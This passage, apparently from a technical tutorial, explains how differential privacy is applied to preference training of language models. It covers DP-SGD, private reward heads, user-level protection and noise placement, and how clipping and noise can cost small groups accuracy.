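In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun give an example of a prompt for which label DP is too weak. A person asks a chatbot whether to switch Parkinson's drugs and mentions that they are 35, write software in the Bay Area and were diagnosed two years ago. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the description. Label DP can flip the person's recorded choice between two answers, but it doesn't hide these details.

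Label DP is also weak when one person makes many related choices, because it protects each choice separately. The usual remedy for both problems is DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients instead of the choices.

### DP-SGD step by step

Ordinary training needs only the total gradient of a batch. DP-SGD computes the gradient g of each comparison separately and shortens it if it is longer than a fixed limit C:

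clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum, divides by the batch size and takes a training step as usual.

In the earlier example with three weights, the gradients are (−0.5, 0, −1), (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0). If C is 1, only the first is too long, and clipping shortens it to (−0.45, 0, −0.89). The sum becomes (−0.95, 0, −1.39), and solving the server's equations still gives the signs for A, B and A. Clipping alone therefore hides no choices, but it limits how far one comparison can move the sum, so that a fixed amount of noise can cover any comparison.

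The last part, accounting, tracks how much of a comparison's privacy budget training uses. Each step that includes the comparison uses some of the budget, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps when each step uses little. Choosing batches at random lowers the total, because an attacker doesn't know which steps included a given comparison. Cho and Sun train for about 1,000 steps, and each comparison has a 0.2% chance of being included in each step. They set a target ε, and the software calculates how much noise to add to meet it.

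### Noise on three billion weights

Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to DPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with Anthropic's dialogue data, ε = 16 and C = 1. Reward accuracy was 55%, against 64% without privacy. The preferred response's average reward lead over the rejected one was 0.01 instead of 0.39. The loss fell only to 0.688 from 0.693, its value when the model scores both responses equally. The model lost most of what it could have learned, and there was hardly any formal protection, since an ε of 16 lets an attacker's odds change by a factor of almost nine million. Llama and Pythia models of similar size gave similar results.

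Training used each comparison once, so privacy loss did not accumulate over steps, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.37 per weight. But the length of a random vector grows with the square root of its number of entries, and with about three billion weights, the noise vector was about 20,000 long. The 64 clipped gradients in a batch added up to a length of at most 64, so the noise was more than 300 times as long as the signal.

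Yet this noise would barely hide a choice from an attacker who knows the text. If they also know everything else in the batch, they can subtract it and look only at the component along the preference axis. The clipped gradient contributes 1 or −1 there, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.37, so they would read the choice correctly 99.7% of the time. At ε = 1, the same accounting requires a standard deviation of about 4.3, which would reduce the attacker's success rate to 59%.

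The text itself is much harder to recover. If a gradient of length 1 is spread over three billion weights, its typical entry is about 0.00002. Attacks such as DAGER and TIGER, which reconstruct text from those entries, would presumably fail under noise of 0.37, although an attacker with a short list of possible texts could still test each one. DP-SGD has to add noise in every direction because it doesn't assume that the attacker knows the text, but most of that noise doesn't help hide the choice.

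Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the training settings. DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch has more signal for the same noise, and the error bound that Jiang and colleagues give falls in proportion to the batch size. They kept the batch size of 64 and the learning rate from ordinary DPO. AdamW, their optimizer, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. When that gradient is nearly all noise, the useful part of the step could shrink by a factor of several hundred, and only a higher learning rate would make up for it. They tried clipping limits from 0.1 to 100 without clear improvement, but as long as most gradients exceed the limit, raising it scales signal and noise together, and AdamW cancels the change.

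DP-SGD is also hard to run on large models. These models train on several processors that each hold part of every gradient, but clipping requires the full gradient of one comparison in one place. On the hardware tested, DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary DPO for the 3B model and needed over 80 GB of memory on each processor, and larger models did not fit.

### A private reward head

Training fewer weights reduces the noise. Cho and Sun freeze Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, and train only a reward head on top of it with DP-SGD. The table shows how long the noise vector would be if the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 1. The signal from a batch of 64 again has a length of at most 64.

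| What trains | Weights | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head on Gemma-2B | 2,049 | 45 |
| Adapters in Gemma-2B's last block | 102,400 | 320 |
| All of Qwen2.5-3B | about 3 billion | 55,000 |

Clipping also suits a reward head better than it suits DPO. A reward head's gradient is a coefficient between 0 and 1 times the difference between two representations, so its length is at most twice that of the longest representation. An engineer can set the clipping threshold C to that maximum and never clip anything. A DPO gradient has no such limit because it contains the gradient of a log-probability, which can become arbitrarily large when a response is very unlikely.

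The second stage is best-of-N sampling with the private reward model. It doesn't access the comparisons, so answering any number of questions uses no more of the privacy budget. PrivBoN starts from an ordinary reward model, so every answer uses some of the budget.

The drawback is that the chatbot's answer can only be as good as its best candidate. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. With two or four candidates, the reward model picked a made-up number. With eight or more, the candidates included refusals, and the reward model picked one of those.

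Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogues and tested on 8,000 others. They compared their head with two methods that train adapters: private DPO, and a pipeline that uses half the data to train a private reward model and the other half to train the chatbot privately. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred response higher.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
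|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward head | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model, then private chatbot training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The results table has no row for the same head trained without noise, so it is unclear how much privacy reduced accuracy. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improved accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is close to the variation between random seeds. Cho and Sun take this as a sign that the frozen model's representations limit accuracy. That is plausible, and it would mean that privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. But private DPO's accuracy changes just as little with ε, and that does not show that noise did no harm there.

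The gap between the head and private DPO is also hard to interpret. For the two adapter methods, the score is each response's raw log-probability, whereas DPO normally compares that with the reference model's log-probability. Without this comparison, a long answer tends to score lower than a short one regardless of quality, so the 52% may understate what private DPO learned.

The head did better at ε = 0.5 than Qwen did at ε = 16, most likely because it has about 1.5 million times fewer noisy weights. But the two experiments also differ in the underlying model, the number of comparisons and the number of passes, and neither paper tested both approaches on the same model. PrivDPO, which protects only the choice, reached 60% to 65% on the same kind of dialogues at ε = 1, though with other models and more data. Protecting the text as well may therefore reduce performance by anything from almost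 nothing to about five points.

Cho and Sun also ran simulations in which they knew the true rewards. In a test with seven weights, 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy, private DPO made the policy worse in all 30 runs, while their own method did so in 6.7% of runs. With a penalty half as strong, both methods almost always improved the policy. With a still weaker penalty and only 100 comparisons, private DPO did better. The advantage of putting all the noise into the reward model thus depends on how far the policy may move from its starting point.

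Private training of the language model itself can work in other settings. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on maths problems with the prompts protected at ε = 8. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 51.6% on one set of problems and from 70.7% to 74.3% on another. A control run with the same noise but no reward signal stayed at the starting accuracy. The rewards were for mathematics, so the result doesn't show that the same method could learn human preferences.

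### How the cost falls with more data

For a reward head with d weights and n comparisons, Cho and Sun prove an upper bound on how far the finished chatbot falls short of the best possible one, by the same measure as in the earlier result on flipped choices. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most of order

d / n + d / (n²ε²)

The term d / n is the ordinary statistical error, which exists without privacy too. The rest is the error that privacy adds. If n doubles, the statistical error halves and the added error falls to a quarter. As with the trusted curator described earlier, the added error becomes negligible in a large project, unlike the extra error from flipping choices. Cho and Sun also prove that, once n is at least d / ε, no private method can improve on their rate by more than logarithmic factors.

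The proof contains the logarithmic factors log²(n/δ) · log(1/δ), whose product is about 5,500 for 32,000 comparisons and δ = 0.00001. If all other constants were equal, the error added by privacy would be 69% of the statistical error at ε = 0.5, 17% at ε = 1 and 4% at ε = 2. Without the logarithmic factors, privacy would add almost no error, because the formula's two terms are equal when n is 1 / ε², which is only four comparisons at ε = 0.5.

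The theorem doesn't quite cover the experiment either. It assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the representation, and that there are enough comparisons to pin down every direction the head can use:

n ≥ (32L² / λ) · log(d / ρ)

Here L is the maximum length of a representation, λ measures how much the differences between representations vary in their least varied direction, and ρ is the chance that the bound fails. Since λ can't exceed 4L² / d, a head with 2,048 weights needs at least 174,000 comparisons for 95% confidence, which is more than the 161,000 in Anthropic's whole dataset.

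### Fifty choices by one person

Suppose someone distrusts prescription drugs, and this decides 50 of their choices. Their phone randomly flips choices at ε = 1, which leaves 73% unchanged on average. An attacker who goes by the majority will identify the distrust more than 99.9% of the time.

The direct fix is to divide the privacy budget among the choices. If all 50 together may use ε = 1, each gets 0.02, and the phone keeps a choice with probability 50.5%. An attacker who takes the majority vote is then right 53% of the time. This is more protection than ε = 1 guarantees, since ε = 1 allows accuracy of up to 73%. The attacker could reach 73% only if all 50 recorded choices pointed the same way, which almost never happens with so much flipping. However, the model needs 10,000 of these noisy comparisons to learn as much as it would from one true comparison.

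In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues work out what this does to a reward head. With n people who make m choices each, dividing the budget gives an error in the weights of order

d√m / (ε√n)

Asking everyone for four times as many choices should halve the error, but under this bound it doubles.

### Averaging each person's gradients

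Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, protects all of a person's choices but not the text. It relies on averages varying less than single values. If everyone judges by the same standard, the average gradient over one person's m choices will differ from other people's averages by an amount of order 1 / √m. One person can then move the total only slightly, so a little noise can hide that person's choices.

The guarantee has to hold for any data, so the method tests for this similarity at each step. It computes each selected person's average gradient and counts how many pairs of these averages lie within a distance τ of each other. It adds noise to this count and stops training if the result is too low. Otherwise, it removes outliers. It drops any average with fewer than half of the group within 2τ, keeps any with at least two thirds, and decides at random for those in between. Finally, it averages the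 remaining gradients and adds noise proportional to τ, rather than to the clipping limit as in DP-SGD.

The error is then of order

d / √(nm) + d√d / (√m · nε)

so that four times as many choices per person halve both terms. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every method with this guarantee has an error of at least order d / √(nm) + √d / (√m · nε). Their own privacy term is larger by a factor of d, which is a lot for a head with thousands of weights.

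One of the theorems seems to contain a slip, because its formula gives more noise as ε grows, when it should give less. In the experiments, noise fell as ε rose. The table compares this noise with the noise for a simpler method that clips each person's average gradient to a fixed length.

| ε | Choices per person | AUP-RLHF | Clipping each person's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
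| 1 | 50 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The noise grows with the number of choices per person because the total number of choices was fixed, so more choices per person meant fewer people to hide among. Zhang and colleagues write that their method needs less noise at the same ε and number of choices, which is true in most cases but not at ε = 1 with 50 choices. The simpler method also protects more, because clipping a person's whole contribution covers their prompts as well as their choices.

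To test whether the reward models were useful, the researchers used them to train chatbots to summarise Reddit posts, with 50 choices from each of 1,800 people. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those of a model that had no preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so skipping preference training would have been better. At ε = 8, the summaries of a Gemma model trained with AUP-RLHF won 63% of the time, up from 39%. That is usable, but the protection is weak. The paper gives no reward accuracy, so its results can't be compared with the percentages for single comparisons.

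### Where to add the noise

All the preference experiments above assume a trusted party that holds the data and adds the noise. In decentralised training, the phones could add it instead. Who adds the noise affects which attackers the guarantee covers, as explained earlier, and how much noise ends up in the model.

Suppose 10,000 phones each send an update clipped to length 1, and a standard deviation of 1 per weight gives enough protection.

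| Who adds the noise | Noise per phone | Noise in the sum | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each phone, for itself | 1 | 100 | Each noisy update |
| All phones together, with secure aggregation | 0.01 | 1 | The noisy sum |
| A trusted server | 0 | 1 | Each exact update |

If each phone has to hide its own update, the sum contains noise from 10,000 separate sources. The noise partly cancels, but the total is still 100 times what a trusted server would add. To get the average update as accurate as the trusted server's, the company would need 100 million phones. The increase in noise is smaller for small projects, but still noticeable. If the 64 comparisons in one of Cho and Sun's batches came from 64 phones that each added full noise, the sum would be eight times as noisy as with a trusted server.

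Secure aggregation needs much less noise, because the phones only have to hide the sum. But the noise in the sum depends on every phone adding its share. If a third of them drop out, the standard deviation falls to 0.82 of its intended value, so each phone should add about 22% more noise from the start. If the operator controls half the phones, it can subtract the noise they added, which leaves 0.71 of the intended value.

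AUP-RLHF currently needs a trusted server because it compares people's gradients pair by pair, and secure aggregation would hide the individual gradients. DP-SGD with a clipped update per phone needs only the sum of the updates, so it would work with secure aggregation. The preference papers discussed here did not test that combination, and their accuracy figures do not measure how well training works when phones add all their own noise.

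## What privacy costs small groups

The accuracy figures from Jiang and colleagues and from Cho and Sun are averages over all test comparisons, and an average can hide a large loss in a small group. If a group supplies 1% of the comparisons and the model's accuracy on them falls from 65% to 50%, the average drops by only 0.15 percentage points, much less than the variation between random seeds.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of people with chronic insomnia would choose the sedative answer. They have probably heard the advice about caffeine many times, so they may not agree with everyone else. The company asks 200 of them and 20,000 other people, and each phone applies randomized response, flipping the choice with probability q. To correct for the flips, the company subtracts q from the recorded share and divides by 1 − 2q. The division also magnifies the random error. If a group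 of n people is evenly split, the standard error of its estimated share, which is roughly the typical size of a miss, is

standard error = 1 / (2√n · (1 − 2q))

| | 200 people | 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True choices | 3.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Flipped, ε = 1 | 7.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Flipped, ε = 0.5 | 14.4 points | 1.4 points |

The first row isn't zero because the people asked are only a sample of their group.

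Flipping multiplies the error by the same factor in both groups, 2.2 at ε = 1 and 4.1 at ε = 0.5. But at ε = 1 this adds 4.1 percentage points to the small group's error and 0.4 to the large group's. If 60% of people with insomnia prefer the sedative answer, the company would misidentify the majority preference 0.2% of the time with true choices, 9% at ε = 1 and 24% at ε = 0.5. With 20,000 people and the same 60% majority, it would practically never misidentify it.

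A trusted curator would add noise only to the total. One choice changes the total by 1, so the standard method at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 people. For the group of 200, that is 0.7 percentage points, which raises the overall error only from 3.5 to 3.6 points. The small group's large loss of accuracy therefore comes from hiding each choice from the company itself.

These figures assume that the company estimates each group separately. A single reward model gives each answer one score. If nothing in the prompt identifies people with insomnia, the model learns the pooled preference with or without privacy, and they count for 1% of it. Privacy can only reduce what the model could otherwise have learned about the group, for example from prompts that mention insomnia.

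### How clipping and noise can favour the majority

DP-SGD can affect groups less evenly than random flipping does, because it shortens long gradients, and a model's gradients tend to be long where it predicts badly. In a reward model, those are the choices to which it assigned low probability.

A batch might contain nine comparisons from a large group, each with the gradient (0.5, 0), and one from a small group with the gradient (0, 6). The gradients add up to (4.5, 6), so the training step mostly helps the small group. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 changes the sum to (4.5, 1), so the step mostly helps the large group. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per weight is less than a quarter of the large group's signal, but as large as the small group's.

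Clipping also distorts the result when people disagree about the same pair. If 60% choose A, ordinary training settles where the model gives A a probability of 60%, because the majority's coefficients of size 0.4 then balance the minority's of size 0.6. Capping the coefficient at 0.4 shortens only the minority's gradients at that point, and the model settles at 73% instead. With a cap of 0.1 it settles at 93%, so it learns a 60/40 split as near-consensus. With Cho and Sun's reward head, an engineer can avoid this by setting the limit high enough never to clip, but that requires more noise.

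Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first showed this kind of harm in neural networks trained with DP-SGD. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits, using only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without clipping or noise, the network recognised 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the eights to 93%. With both, at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 77% on the eights and 98% on the twos, and longer training did not close the gap.

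The same pattern appeared in less artificial data. A model that classified faces by gender, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. Another model, which classified tweets as positive or negative, was trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. It lost far more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. The tweet task was still partly artificial, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had added a telltale emoji to 90% of the tweets to make it easier.

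Their federated experiment is the closest to decentralised preference training. It trained a model to predict the next word using posts from 80,000 Reddit users. In the private version, the server clipped each participant's update and added noise to the sum. Overall accuracy was about 18% with and without privacy. But the private model was less accurate for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and more accurate for those with very small vocabularies, because it favoured the most common words. These differences appeared even though the privacy budget was above 10, which is weak protection.

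### Which groups lose most

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, split the extra loss that a private training step causes for a group into two terms, one for clipping and one for noise. The noise term is approximately

(η² / 2) · s² · T

where η is the step size, s is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and T measures how sharply the group's loss curves, added up over all weights. For a reward head on a frozen language model, T works out as the group's average of P(1 − P) · ‖v‖². Here P is the probability the model gives to response A, and v is again the difference between the two representations. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.105 when the model is 88% sure. Noise should therefore hurt a group most if the model finds its comparisons close, or if the responses it judges have very different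 representations. Neither depends on the group's size, and Tran and colleagues also found in their experiments that relative size was not a main factor.

Their result on clipping is weaker than it first appears. They prove that clipping harms group a more than group b if

‖g_a‖ · (p_a − p_a² / 2) ≥ 2.5C + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b² / 2)

where g is a group's average gradient, p its share of the data and C the clipping limit. For a group with 1% of the data, g_a would have to be longer than 250 times C plus 249 times the length of g_b. A small group could suffer badly without coming near that condition.

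Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping harms small groups mainly by changing the direction of the gradient sum. In the batch of ten comparisons, clipping turned the sum by about 40 degrees. If it had only made the sum shorter, a larger step size could have compensated. To test their argument, they trained two networks without noise on a set of digits with few eights. The network with only the length errors from clipping reached 93.5% accuracy on the eights, while the network with only the direction errors reached 84.1%.

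Their remedy multiplies all gradients by the same factor and clips only those still too long. A factor of one sixth shrinks the sum of the ten gradients to (0.75, 1) without changing its direction, but both groups' signals are then no larger than the noise. The method adjusts the factor during training based on a noisy count of long gradients, which uses very little of the privacy budget.

| Test images | No privacy | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with uniform scaling |
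|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Digit 8, about 1% of training images | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Faces without glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Faces with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

The privacy budget was 5.90 for the digits and 2.49 for the faces, which the model classified by gender. Uniform scaling improved accuracy for every group and narrowed both gaps, though it didn't restore the accuracy of training without privacy.

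The two digit experiments used similar shares of eights and similar privacy budgets, but networks trained with DP-SGD correctly classified 77% of the eights in one and 26% in the other. The experiments used different networks and training settings, which evidently affect accuracy a great deal.

### Better settings and better clipping

Developers often choose the learning rate and other settings for ordinary training and then reuse them with DP-SGD. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the harm comes from this reuse. It compared two groups, such as men and women in census records, in each of six datasets at ε = 5. With reused settings, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between the groups on four datasets. Choosing the settings for DP-SGD itself raised overall accuracy on all six and narrowed the gap on three. On one of those three,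 which concerns whether a defendant will be arrested again, the gap was no longer wider than with ordinary training.

Tuning did not narrow the accuracy gap on the digits or on the faces with glasses. Esipova and colleagues' uniform scaling helped the tuned models on those two datasets but left the gap unchanged on the other four. Demelius and colleagues conclude that neither tuning nor scaling is reliable. Tuning also leaks information about the data, because every trial run uses the same private records, and the ε of a single run doesn't include that privacy loss.

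Some methods adjust the clipping limit during training, which can make matters worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which such a method estimates the average of data with 60% of the values near 0 and 40% near 1. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink, and the method lowers the limit to match them. It then clips every minority gradient to the same tiny length. The estimate ends up at 0, though the true average is 0.4. This is the same false consensus as in the earlier 60:40 split, but here the method lowers the limit by itself.

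Their solution is to set a fixed minimum for the limit. They tested it on digits with about 600 eights and on a balanced set of clothing pictures, in which shirts, pullovers and coats are easy to confuse. Accuracy on the worst class was more than 10 points higher than without the minimum and 5 points higher than with a constant limit. The clothing result suggests that a group can lose accuracy because it is hard to tell apart from others, even when it is the same size. The same could happen to people who judge the same prompts as the majority by a slightly different standard.

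### When private training narrowed the gap

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which adding privacy reduced inequality. It compares ordinary training with group-robust training, which focuses on whichever group currently has the highest loss and needs to know each record's group. One task was to recognise hair colour in about 163,000 celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. With ordinary training, the accuracy gap between the best and worst group grew from 55.6 points without privacy to 77.0 at ε = 0.99. With group-robust training, it shrank from 51.4 points to 5.6.

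The gap narrowed on four of the five datasets, though on blog posts it barely changed, going from 0.078 to 0.077 on a quality score between 0 and 1. It widened on the fifth dataset, recordings of company earnings calls. The narrower gaps also came with worse overall performance, and a small gap between groups is of little use if the model works badly for all of them. Overall accuracy on the photographs fell from 95.3% to 87.3%, and the quality score on American product reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.34.

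Group-robust training is known to need something that stops the model from fitting the training data too closely, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that the noise does this. This is plausible, but the reported privacy budgets may be too low. Group-robust training computes its group weights from private losses, so one person's record can affect how much other people's records count. The paper gives the same ε for both kinds of training, which suggests that the budget does not cover those weights.

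Results on language models are mixed too. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tested VaultGemma-1B, a Google model pretrained with DP-SGD at ε = 2. Given pairs of sentences that differed only in a stereotype, the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 58.0% of cases, against 63.0% for a non-private model of the same size. An unbiased model would score 50%. When the models wrote freely, neither was consistently less biased. On questions about tables and short passages, both did little better than guessing, so those tests could not measure bias. The two models also come from different generations of the Gemma family, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. Even a model with weaker stereotypes can predict a small group's preferences badly.

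None of these experiments trained a reward model on human choices, so applying their results to preference data is an inference. The mechanism should carry over to DP-SGD on a whole language model, where clipping is hard to avoid. But a model can tell an eight from a two by how they look, while a small group of annotators may judge exactly the same texts as everyone else and disagree. The group's choices would then look like mistakes, and even a model trained without privacy could not match both groups' preferences.

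Measuring the effect would also take more test data than private preference experiments normally set aside. Cho and Sun tested on 8,000 comparisons. A group with 1% of them would have 80, so the standard error of its reward accuracy would be about 5 points, as large as many of the differences being measured.

### Unequal privacy risk

Small groups might lose accuracy and still be easier to attack. An ε of 1 sets the same upper limit on everyone's risk, but actual risks below that limit can differ. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured these differences with membership inference. They trained hundreds of models, each with a random part of the data left out, and checked how often an attacker could tell whether a given record had been used. They expressed the risk as twice the attacker's accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0.

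| Data | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD with group limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Faces | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| Census records | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points. DP-SGD narrowed the gap but did not remove it. The most exposed groups were those whose records contributed most to the gradient relative to the group's size. The digits are about equally common, so that test can't show whether group size affects exposure. Still, a small group that the model fits poorly would have large gradients, and the model may have to memorise the group's choices because the general pattern doesn't predict them.

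The last column shows Yang and colleagues' remedy, which sets a lower clipping limit for groups that contribute more. On the digits, it lowered accuracy by about 2 points, on top of the 1.4 points lost to DP-SGD. This remedy conflicts with those for unequal accuracy, which try to preserve long gradients so that the model can learn from them. Yang and colleagues report that their method did not worsen unequal accuracy, but it did not repair it either.

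### What a company could do for a small group

Training a separate reward model for the group would stop the majority from outvoting it, much as FedBiscuit trains different selectors for different clusters of users. If each person's comparisons go into only one model, the models' privacy budgets don't have to be added together. But the group then has only its own comparisons to offset the noise. Under Cho and Sun's bound, with the same assumptions as before and ε = 1, the error that privacy adds would be about a quarter of the ordinary statistical error with 20,000 comparisons, and sixteen times the ordinary statistical error with 200. These numbers are only a rough guide, because 200 comparisons could not determine the head's 2,000 weights even without privacy.

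The company would also have to know who has insomnia, which is itself private information. If the phones randomised this answer too, at ε = 1, about 146 of the 200 people with insomnia would report having it, but so would about 5,400 of the 20,000 without it. Fewer than 3% of the people in the resulting "insomnia group" would have insomnia. Even at ε = 5, only 60% would, and this privacy budget would be in addition to the one for the choices.

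**Reweighting** gives the group's comparisons more influence on a shared model. This uses no extra privacy budget if the phones have already flipped some of the choices and group membership is public. Reweighting adds no information, so the standard error for 200 people stays at 7.7 points.

Reweighting is harder with DP-SGD. Multiplying the group's gradients by ten before clipping doesn't change those already at the clipping limit. Multiplying them after clipping lets each member move the sum ten times as far, so the company must add ten times as much noise or accept a much weaker privacy guarantee for that group. Copying each of the group's comparisons ten times has the same drawback, because the copies can together use ten times the privacy budget. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore warn that oversampling and reweighting cannot be combined directly with DP-SGD.

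**Asking more people** is the only one of these remedies that adds information without weakening anyone's protection. The company would need about 940 people with insomnia to bring the error back to 3.5 points at ε = 1, and about 3,300 at ε = 0.5. For a rare condition, that many volunteers may not exist. If the company instead asked the same 200 people five related questions under a shared budget of 1, each choice would get 0.2, and the error of their average would be 15.9 points even if the answers were independent, compared with 7.7 points for a single question at ε = 1.

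If the group trusts someone to hold its true choices, the company could train one model on everyone and estimate only a few numbers for the group, such as how much more it favours medication. At ε = 1, privacy adds 0.7 points of error to the estimate if there is only one such number. With ten numbers under the same total privacy budget, it would add 7.1 points to each, so the company would have to choose the few questions about the group that matter most.
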